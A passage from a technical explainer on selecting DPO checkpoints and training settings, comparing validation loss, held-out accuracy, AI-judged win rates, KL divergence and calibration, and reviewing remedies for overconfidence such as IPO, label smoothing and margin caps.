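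At the other extreme, one of He and colleagues' DPO runs on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at a win rate of 84.7% and finished at 84.4%. Win rates in their main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, so this drop is too small to indicate a decline. A developer therefore can't assume that over-optimisation has begun by any particular epoch.

Barla and colleagues explain the risk in terms of coverage, meaning how often the training data contains the responses that a policy would write. For one prompt, they measure it by summing, over all responses,

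(policy's probability)² / (probability of the response in the data),

and they then average over prompts. The sum is 1 when the policy and the data have the same distribution. If the data contains one kind of answer 99% of the time and the policy gives another kind 99% of the time, the sum is 98. Estimates of how good that policy is then depend on a handful of examples.

Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest value of this sum over all possible policies, including absurd ones. If the data contains almost no examples of some kind of answer, the implicit reward for such answers can be far too high by accident, and nothing in the loss corrects it. Barla and colleagues designed an alternative whose guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives each word the lowest probability that any of them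 assigns. With two or three policies, win rates rose and then stayed level. The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and the method doesn't produce a single model that a developer can save.

### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Barla and colleagues also compared the epoch with the lowest validation loss to the one with the highest win rate. The two differed, and choosing by loss gave a worse policy. They report that higher validation losses went with better win rates, which suggests that the policy kept improving after the loss reached its minimum. The theory of calibration and refinement makes this order plausible, because growing overconfidence can raise the loss while the model is still learning to rank. But they trained each model with one seed and saved one checkpoint per epoch, so the gap between the two epochs is only roughly known.

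They conclude that early stopping "is not an option" because a developer can't monitor the quality of generated text during training, but their own figures suggest that checking the win rate once per epoch was feasible. An epoch of DPO on the Llama model took 3.61 hours, while generating and judging answers to the 805 prompts took about half an hour on one recent GPU. Those timings are for their ensemble method, and plain DPO generates text faster.

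*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* is the largest study of validation loss as a guide to DPO. It covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and beta, running one epoch on 258,622 pairs each time. After each run, they computed the log loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and scored the final model on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks, in which an AI judge assesses free-form answers. The other seven tested mathematics, science, common sense, truthfulness and the ability to follow precise instructions.

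Normalised regret measures how far the chosen setting falls short of the best one. It is the gap between their scores divided by the gap between the best and worst scores. A regret of 0 means the choice was the best available, and 1 means it was the worst. If the settings score between −1.0 and 1.2 and the chosen one scores 0.03, the regret is about 0.53.

Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the seven capability benchmarks and 0.62 on the four chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. Pooled over model sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall results was only 0.14.

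Because beta affects the loss, the researchers also ranked learning rates within each value of beta, once by validation loss and once by the share of training pairs with a positive margin. The table gives each statistic's rank correlation with the overall benchmark score.

| Model size (parameters) | Low validation loss, all settings | Low validation loss, within each beta | High training accuracy, within each beta |
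|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8 billion | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14 billion | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Neither statistic is reliable. Training accuracy tracked the results almost perfectly in the two smallest models but not in the larger ones. Since each beta was combined with only a few learning rates, a few more runs could easily change the within-beta correlations. The accuracy is also measured on training pairs, so the last column is weak evidence about held-out accuracy.

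Validation loss performed less badly in a preliminary search from the same study. An optimiser chose 20 settings per model to minimise validation loss, over a wider range of betas. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.21 over all benchmarks, 0.16 on the capability benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. One plausible reason is that a wider search includes some very poor settings, which have a high loss and so are not selected. The starting models also differed, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

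This evidence is more useful for choosing training settings than for deciding when to stop. Every loss was measured at the end of a run, and two runs with different learning rates can differ in ways that two checkpoints of one run can't. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust comparisons of DPO runs by raw validation loss, but it doesn't show that the lowest point of a single run's loss curve is a bad place to stop. It also didn't test recalibrated log loss.

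### Choosing the highest held-out accuracy

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the "ranking accuracy" of preference-trained models, which is how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most models scored below 60%. Ranking accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy in DPO, which measures only whether the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began.

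The loss on a pair can be low even when the policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 25 higher than the preferred one, perhaps because it is shorter. Training that closes the gap by 20 produces a margin of 2 at a beta of 0.1. The log loss on the pair is then only 0.13, but the rejected response is still more likely under the policy. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a policy was close to its reference, but moved in opposite directions once it was far enough away.

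He and colleagues report a similar pattern for ordinary held-out accuracy. They trained DPO policies on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. As the policies' KL divergence from the reference grew, their accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs kept improving, but the rate at which GPT-5.2 preferred their new answers to the starting model's peaked and then fell.

The points on the curve appear to be separate runs with different betas, not checkpoints from a single run whose accuracy kept climbing after the best stopping point. A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model, so the plot mainly shows that choosing beta by held-out accuracy gives a value too small for the best win rate.

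Najafi and Fyshe also found that choosing beta by held-out accuracy led to the smallest value they tried, 0.01, at every model size. DPO reached its highest win rate at that value for the 360-million-parameter and eight-billion-parameter models. For the one-billion-parameter model, the win rate collapsed at 0.01 but reached 51.4% late in training at 0.05.

Accuracy may also rise while win rate falls partly because the people and the model doing the judging prefer different answers. In He and colleagues' experiment, people labelled the held-out pairs, but GPT-5.2 judged the new answers. A policy that gets better at predicting the human labels could therefore have a lower win rate under GPT-5.2 without its answers getting worse by the labellers' standards. Having people judge some of the new answers would show whether the answers got worse by human standards too.

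Another of their measurements does follow a single run, apparently one of their own variant of DPO. At five points, they sampled two new answers to each of 1,000 prompts and checked whether the policy's implicit reward preferred the same one as GPT-5.2. Agreement fell from 60.3% after a fifth of an epoch to 54.6% at the end, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, and most of the fall came between the first two measurements. The implicit reward could have become worse at judging the policy's own text, or the policy's answers could have become more alike and so harder for anyone to rank. Either way, accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs wouldn't have revealed the decline.

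### Too early by loss, too late by accuracy?

Together, these results suggest that validation loss reaches its minimum too early, because overconfidence pushes it up while the policy is still improving, and that accuracy peaks too late, because the policy keeps learning to rank existing responses after the responses it generates have started to get worse. If so, the best checkpoint lies between those two points.

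| Study | How the compared policies differed | Statistic | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barla and colleagues | Epochs of the same run | Validation log loss | A worse epoch, probably too early |
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | Learning rate and beta | Validation log loss | Settings about halfway between best and worst |
| He and colleagues | Mostly beta, it seems | Held-out accuracy | Policies too far from the reference |
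| Najafi and Fyshe | Beta | Held-out accuracy | The smallest beta, good for some models and bad for one |

Only the first row shows change over time within a run, and it supports only the claim about loss. The claim about accuracy is based on comparisons between different values of beta. Using these comparisons as an analogy for training time is reasonable, because a smaller beta and a longer run both tend to move a policy further from its reference. But two policies can be equally far from the reference and still differ from each other.

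When He and colleagues varied the amount of training data, held-out accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, while win rates kept improving well beyond that. A developer who stopped adding data when accuracy stopped rising would have stopped too soon in that experiment. If win rates peak before the end of the first epoch, as they often did in the summarisation experiments, the best checkpoint may come before validation loss reaches its lowest point.

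To settle the question, researchers would need to track log loss, recalibrated log loss, accuracy and win rate at closely spaced checkpoints of the same run, for several betas and seeds. None of the four studies does this. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* comes closest, with benchmark scores at about eleven points in each run, but in its main experiment the researchers computed validation loss only once per run.

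Until someone does it, this explanation is more useful for shortlisting checkpoints than for choosing one. A sensible shortlist includes the checkpoint with the lowest loss, the one with the highest accuracy, one or two between them, and at least one earlier than both. One can then choose among them by comparing the answers each policy generates.

### Judging new answers

A practical comparison takes five steps:

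1. Finish the planned run and pick about five saved checkpoints.
2. Have each checkpoint answer the same few hundred prompts, none of which appears in the training data.
3. Ask two AI judges from different developers to compare each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, showing every pair in both orders.
4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference on the same answers, and run a few capability benchmarks.
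5. Compare the best two or three checkpoints with each other directly, on new prompts if possible.

Comparing two checkpoints directly uses judges' time better than comparing each with the starting model. Suppose checkpoint A beats the starting model 70% of the time, and checkpoint B beats A 54% of the time. If judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model, B beats the starting model about 73% of the time. With 805 prompts, the three-point difference between the checkpoints' win rates against the starting model is about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the rates are independent. The direct result of 54% is 2.3 standard errors from an even split. Pairing the scores by prompt would narrow the gap between the two methods.

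Evaluating checkpoints takes a moderate amount of compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the 70 runs on the main dataset, each evaluated about eleven times, used 6,723 GPU-hours for training and 2,603 for evaluation. That is roughly 3.4 GPU-hours per checkpoint for eleven benchmarks and two judges, almost regardless of model size. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took about 165 GPU-hours per run, so evaluating five checkpoints would add about a tenth. Training the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 23 GPU-hours per run, so the same evaluation would take nearly as much compute as the training.

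Developers who want to compare whole runs as well as checkpoints can save money by judging early. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings by overall benchmark score correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 to 0.90 for models of up to eight billion parameters, and at 0.63 for the largest. But a single early reading is a weak reason to abandon a setting. In a repeat of the experiment on UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat benchmarks in the 1.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.08 after 20% of the run, then recovered to 0.72 by about 30%.

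AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers that resemble their own, and a policy can exploit some of these biases. Length bias is the most troublesome for DPO, because a policy trained on pairs whose preferred responses are longer will usually learn to write longer responses. Some benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, offer a win rate that adjusts for length. Showing the judge each pair in both orders deals with position bias. Using a judge from a different model family than both the policy and the model that labelled the training data reduces the risk of mistaking a shared bias for quality.

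A second judge provides a check on the first but doesn't correct biases they share. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge on the same answers. For models of 1.7 billion parameters and more, their overall rankings of nine settings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.98. For the smallest model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to rank. Individual benchmarks were less reliable than the average. At 14 billion parameters, the correlation between the judges' rankings was only 0.45 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

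A developer should look at each judge's results before averaging them. If two judges disagree about which checkpoint is better, a small human comparison is more useful than adding a third automated judge.

### Distance from the reference, and what the model has lost

The KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(p/p_ref) over answers sampled from the policy, which is 0.91 in the three-answer example. It can't be calculated from held-out pairs. Both responses in the example's pair have become less likely, so their average log(p/p_ref) is −2.2, but a KL divergence is never negative.

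KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. On HH-RLHF, He and colleagues report a DPO policy with a divergence of 17 and a win rate of 84.9%. A second round of training on the policy's own rankings raised the divergence to 62 and lowered the win rate to 82.9%. Their own method reached a win rate of 87.8% at a divergence of 47. No fixed limit on KL would have selected the best of these three policies.

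KL is more informative within one run. If it keeps rising after the win rate has stopped improving, the policy is moving further from the reference model without benefit, and the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice. Lower KL can also be a reason to prefer one checkpoint over another when judges can't tell them apart.

Win rates also don't measure losses in other abilities. Najafi and Fyshe tracked average accuracy on ten tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Among the DPO checkpoints of their one-billion-parameter model, the one with the highest win rate, 51.5%, scored 43.7% on these tests. The checkpoint that did best on the tests scored 47.7% and had a win rate of 46.6%. A developer who chose by win rate alone would have given up four percentage points of accuracy to gain about five in win rate.

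In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the best learning rate for the eight-billion-parameter model was ten times as high for the capability benchmarks as for the chat benchmarks. The capability benchmarks also correlated weakly with one another, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27. Averaging them can hide a serious loss in one ability behind small gains in others. If the purpose of the training is chat quality, it is better to choose checkpoints by chat quality and use each capability benchmark separately to rule out those that have lost too much of that ability.

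### Moving a finished policy back towards its reference

A policy that has gone too far can sometimes be brought part of the way back without any retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Their method combines the trained policy p with the reference p_ref to form a new policy, proportional to

p_ref^(1 − λ) × p^λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, and λ = 1 gives the trained policy. Values between 0 and 1 give policies between the two, and values above 1 go further in the direction of training.

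The formula follows from the solution that DPO is based on, in which p is proportional to p_ref × exp(r/beta). Substituting this for p gives a policy proportional to p_ref × exp(λr/beta), which is the best policy for the same reward when beta is replaced by beta/λ. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling beta, if training found the exact solution.

Normalising this mixture would require summing over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time, taking a weighted average of the two models' scores for each possible next token. This approximation requires running both models, which roughly doubles the computation. A developer can try several values of λ on a set of prompts, judge the answers, then keep the mixture or retrain at the beta corresponding to the chosen λ.

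In the three-answer example, a λ of 0.5 gives the following policy.

| Answer | Reference | Trained policy | Realigned, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Third answer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Margin at a beta of 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Realignment has halved the margin. Temperature scaling with k = 0.5 would also halve it and give the same forecast for the pair. But realignment also changes what the policy writes. Temperature scaling changes only the probability that a developer reads off for an existing pair, so the policy would still give the third answer 79% of the time.

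This connection reveals a limit of pairwise accuracy and recalibrated log loss, two of the best statistics for judging a forecaster. They can help a developer choose the direction in which training moves a policy, but not how far the policy should go in that direction. When the mixture applies to whole responses, as in the table, λ multiplies every held-out margin by the same amount. Both statistics are therefore the same for every positive λ, whether the policy has barely left its reference or has moved far beyond the trained policy, even though those policies can differ enormously in the quality of their answers.

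Raw log loss does depend on the distance, and it is lowest when λ equals the constant k that temperature scaling would fit, so k is a natural first value to try on an overconfident policy. If the recalibrated margins were the true differences in reward, the realigned policy would be the best one for the original beta. But held-out pairs can't confirm that the same correction suits the answers the policy now writes, and the original beta may not have been good, so a developer would still need to judge new answers at several values of λ.

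## What the curves reveal about overconfidence

After preference training, a model can be overconfident in three ways, and held-out pairs directly measure only one of them.

Preference-level overconfidence means that the model's preference probabilities are more extreme than the judges' choices justify. In the five-checkpoint example, checkpoint 4 gives each of its picks a 97% chance of being preferred, but judges prefer only 75% of them. Answer-level overconfidence means that a policy's answers to factual questions are correct less often than their probabilities imply, for example if only 75% of the answers it gives with 97% probability are correct. Excessive drift means that the policy has moved further from its reference than the preference data supports.

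A model can have any one of these problems without the other two. Before its first update, a DPO policy gives every pair a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated, and it matches its reference, but it may already be far too sure of its factual answers. If a trained policy's preference probabilities are calibrated at a beta of 0.1, computing its margins with a beta of 0.5 turns a 70% forecast into 98.6% without changing what the policy writes. In the three-answer example, training gave the preferred response a 57% chance of winning. If 57% of judges do prefer it, that forecast is accurate, but the policy now gives a third answer 79% of the time, and no judge has compared that answer with anything. If the prompt asked for a birthday message, no answer is correct or incorrect, so the only problem is drift.

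Detecting answer-level overconfidence requires questions with known answers. Detecting excessive drift requires sampling new answers from the policy to estimate the KL divergence and judge whether the drift has helped.

### Reading the statistics together

Looking at several held-out statistics at once narrows down the cause of a change. The table applies when each change is large compared with its paired standard error.

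| Change between checkpoints | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss rises while accuracy holds or rises | Inflated margins | Has the fitted constant k fallen, with recalibrated log loss steady or lower? |
| Recalibrated log loss rises | The model separates winners from losers less well | Accuracy, and a reliability diagram for each type of prompt, in case one constant no longer fits |
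| Mean margin rises, with no other statistic available | Unknown | Compute the other statistics |
| Log loss rises much faster than the Brier score | A few extreme errors, or wrong labels | Read the 20 pairs with the highest log loss |
| Log loss falls while recalibrated log loss holds | Margins were too small and are growing to the right size | Is k falling towards 1 from above? |
| Recalibrated log loss falls while accuracy holds | The model is better at telling easy pairs from hard ones | Accuracy among the most confident picks |
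| Held-out statistics improve while preferred responses become less likely | Probability is moving to responses outside the pairs | Sample new answers and have them judged |

Raw log loss can rise for more than one reason at once. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, k falls from 0.60 to 0.32 and recalibrated log loss improves, so the rise in raw log loss comes entirely from inflated margins. From checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, k falls again, to 0.22, but recalibrated log loss rises from 0.562 to 0.583, so the margins are still inflating and the model has also become worse at ranking.

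Log loss normally moves more than the Brier score, so "much faster" has to be judged against a baseline. For small calibration errors on evenly matched pairs, log loss rises about twice as much as the Brier score. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, where every margin is too large, it rises nine times as much. In the earlier example with ten bad labels among 1,000, doubling all the margins from 6 to 12 raises log loss more than a thousand times as much as the Brier score.

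Computing the share of total log loss that comes from the worst 1% of pairs also helps. At checkpoint 4, that share is about 4%, because a quarter of all pairs are equally bad. In the example with ten bad labels, the worst 1% contribute nearly all of the loss.

### Reliability diagrams for preference pairs

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. For preference pairs, a developer can draw one in three steps:

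1. For each held-out pair, take the response the model scores higher and the probability it gives that response. This lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by that probability.
3. For each bin, plot the average probability on the horizontal axis and the share of picks that the judge preferred on the vertical axis.

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. An easy mistake is to plot the probability of the recorded winner instead of the probability of the model's pick. Every bin would then show a 100% win rate, because the recorded winner always won.

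The shape of the curve can help distinguish inflated margins from wrong labels. The table gives two invented results for the same 1,300 forecasts. In one, every margin is twice the correct size. In the other, the forecasts are right about which response is better, but 10% of the labels are reversed.

| Average stated probability | Pairs | Picks preferred, margins doubled | Picks preferred, 10% of labels reversed |
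|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.525 | 0.54 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 220 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.96 | 400 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Both models look overconfident, but their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), follow different patterns. When the margins are doubled, the observed log-odds are half the stated ones in every bin, so temperature scaling with k = 0.5 corrects them all. When labels are reversed, the ratio of observed to stated log-odds falls from 0.80 in the lowest bin to 0.59 in the highest, so no single k corrects every bin. Real curves are noisier. In the doubled-margin case, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.035 in the lowest bin and 0.019 in the highest, so only the upper bins give clear evidence.

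Expected calibration error is 0.107 for the doubled margins and 0.058 for the reversed labels. Sampling noise inflates both values, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.02 on average with these bins. A model can also have a low calibration error without being useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions to minimise calibration error alone. Its error fell almost to zero because it guessed at random among the four options.

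A reliability diagram that shows good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good probabilities for choosing among several responses. Thies and colleagues prove that a forecaster can be calibrated on every pair of items and still be miscalibrated about which item comes first, and that the reverse is also possible.

### How preference training affects confidence in answers

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted an answer as confident at 0.95 or above. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

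| Model | Confident answers, pretrained | Share wrong | Confident answers, instruction-tuned | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 4% | 5,499 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 3% | 6,908 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 3% | 5,592 | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3% | 5,326 | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 4% | 8,788 | 23% |

The number of confident errors rose between 10-fold and 35-fold. Part of the rise comes from the tuned models giving two to four times as many confident answers, many of them correct. The confidence measure also overstates confidence in long answers. A three-token answer can score 0.95 with a total probability of only 0.86, so an error rate of 11% isn't proof of overconfidence. Rates near 25% are much harder to explain by answer length.

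In Huang and colleagues' own test, removing the chat format from the prompts eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral-7B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, which doesn't support their claim that most of the increase came from training rather than the format. Mistral made 63 confident errors before tuning, 1,630 afterwards with the chat format, and 864 without it. For Llama, the figures were 18, 637 and 108. Training still had a sizeable effect, since without the format the tuned models made 14 and 6 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones.

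Preference training is also only one stage of instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues separated the stages using Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B made 63 confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 258, DPO to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to 852. DPO accounts for a little under half of the total increase. The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because the paper's tables conflict in places, including on whether instruction-tuned models were more or less accurate than pretrained ones.

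Their ten-epoch experiment is more useful for deciding when to stop. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors, and one epoch raised the count only to 1,630. After eight epochs it was 2,409, and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. In this run, the harm came almost entirely from repeating the data.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with three methods and tested them on seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the model's probability for its chosen label. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

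| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO made confidence less reliable. AUROC did get worse, but average calibration error improved, which they attribute to higher accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, calibration error fell from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A developer watching only calibration error would have missed a large loss in the ability to flag wrong answers. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

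The starting model's confidence was mostly close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the look-up rate only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose how often the system looked up documents.

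This kind of overconfidence is partly reversible. Xiao and colleagues tested three models trained with DPO, and Vicuna-7B, on multiple-choice questions and found calibration errors of 0.142 to 0.201. Temperature scaling of the answer probabilities reduced these to between 0.060 and 0.113. Fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers reduced them further, to between 0.024 and 0.065, and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. But on a test set from a different source, temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned models' open-ended answers over the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, so the effect on general answer quality varied.

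### Does the DPO loss push margins up without limit?

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain their results. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, at every finite margin. They conclude that training drives margins towards infinity and makes the policy give answers with near certainty even when it lacks the knowledge to support them.

The claim about the slope holds for a pair with one fixed label. When judges disagree and the data reflects all of them, the loss is lowest at the margin that matches their true split. If 80% prefer response A, that margin is 1.39.

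Most preference data has only one judgement per pair, though, so the observed share for A is either 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had already identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Even if the true share is 0.8, three judgements will all favour A 51% of the time. The DPO policy that best fits such data never writes B, whatever the value of beta. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is less prone to this overfitting because, in practice, regularisation keeps its scores finite. They also note that early stopping can limit the overfitting in DPO.

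Even with one judgement per pair, margins can grow without limit only if the training pairs are separable. Growth was also modest in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The average gap between the scores of the two most likely first tokens in Mistral's factual answers rose from 3.61 to 4.51 over ten epochs, and Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth.

The step from preference margins to factual answers is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem assumes that the policy widens a margin by scaling up its token scores, but a margin can also widen because the rejected response becomes less likely. When Huang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF instead of UltraFeedback, the largest training margin was 9 instead of 37, yet the policy made more confident factual errors (1,718 instead of 1,630). Small preference margins therefore don't show that a policy's confidence in its answers is justified.

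### What the remedies do to the margins

Several changes to training aim to reduce overconfidence, and each alters the margin that minimises the loss. The table compares a pair where every recorded judgement favours A with a pair where 70% do.

| Training loss | Best margin, all judgements for A | Best margin, 70% for A | σ(m) at the 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, at any beta | No limit | 0.85 | 0.70 |
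| IPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| DPO with label smoothing of 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DPO with margins capped at 3.8 | 3.8 or more | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DPO with a target margin of 1 | No limit | 1.43 | 0.81 |

A larger beta reduces drift but does not fix preference-level overconfidence, because the best margin stays the same. Raising beta had a small effect on answers in Huang and colleagues' one-epoch runs, where confident errors fell from 1,701 at a beta of 0.05 to 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,595 at 0.2.

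Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO (identity preference optimisation) as an alternative to DPO. They show that DPO in effect rewards the log-odds of being preferred. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%, and the reward for certainty is infinite, which overwhelms any KL penalty. IPO rewards the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. If the data contains two responses equally often and A always beats B, A beats a randomly drawn response 75% of the time and B does so 25% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. IPO's squared loss divides this difference of 0.5 by tau, which plays the role of beta, to set the target log-probability gap for every pair. At a tau of 0.1, the target is 5.

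Under IPO, the mean margin levels off near 0.5 instead of continuing to climb. Log loss is still 0.474 when every pair reaches its target, unless it is computed with a conversion from margins to probabilities specific to IPO.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the uniform target pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and too weakly on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also shows that a policy can reach zero loss under this target and still assign the rejected response a higher probability, if the reference favours that response by more than the target gap.

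IPO also allows the policy to drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not the probability of either. In the three-answer example, a policy could meet the target exactly while giving the third answer 90% of the time. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, when the data doesn't cover all responses, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from its reference.

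Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance of being wrong. With smoothing of 0.1, the loss on a pair is 0.9 times the usual loss plus 0.1 times the loss with the label reversed. This stops margins from growing past 2.2, but it makes the model slightly underconfident on pairs where judges disagree. If the training tool also smooths the validation loss, that loss can't fall below 0.325, so it isn't comparable with the loss from an unsmoothed run.

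A target margin has the opposite effect of IPO's target, despite the similar name. Methods such as SimPO subtract a constant from the margin before computing the loss, so the loss is low only when the margin exceeds that constant. With a constant of 1, the best-fitting model assigns an 81% probability to a preference that holds 70% of the time. This overconfidence should inflate the run's raw log loss, so it is better to compare its checkpoints after recalibration.

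Restraining margins doesn't reliably improve a policy's answers. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO reached 38.3%, DPO 46.8% and label-smoothed DPO 47.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same methods reached 24.0%, 22.5% and 23.7%. The standard errors are over one point, so the only clear difference is IPO's lower score on the Llama model.

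Huang and colleagues' remedy caps the margin inside the DPO loss. Once a pair's margin passes the cap, its gradient is zero, so the pair stops contributing to training updates. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of its first token, and falls towards 1.4 as the reference becomes less certain. After eight epochs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors and ordinary DPO made 2,409. But ordinary DPO made only 1,630 after its first epoch, so stopping there would have achieved more than 90% of the cap's reduction in confident errors.
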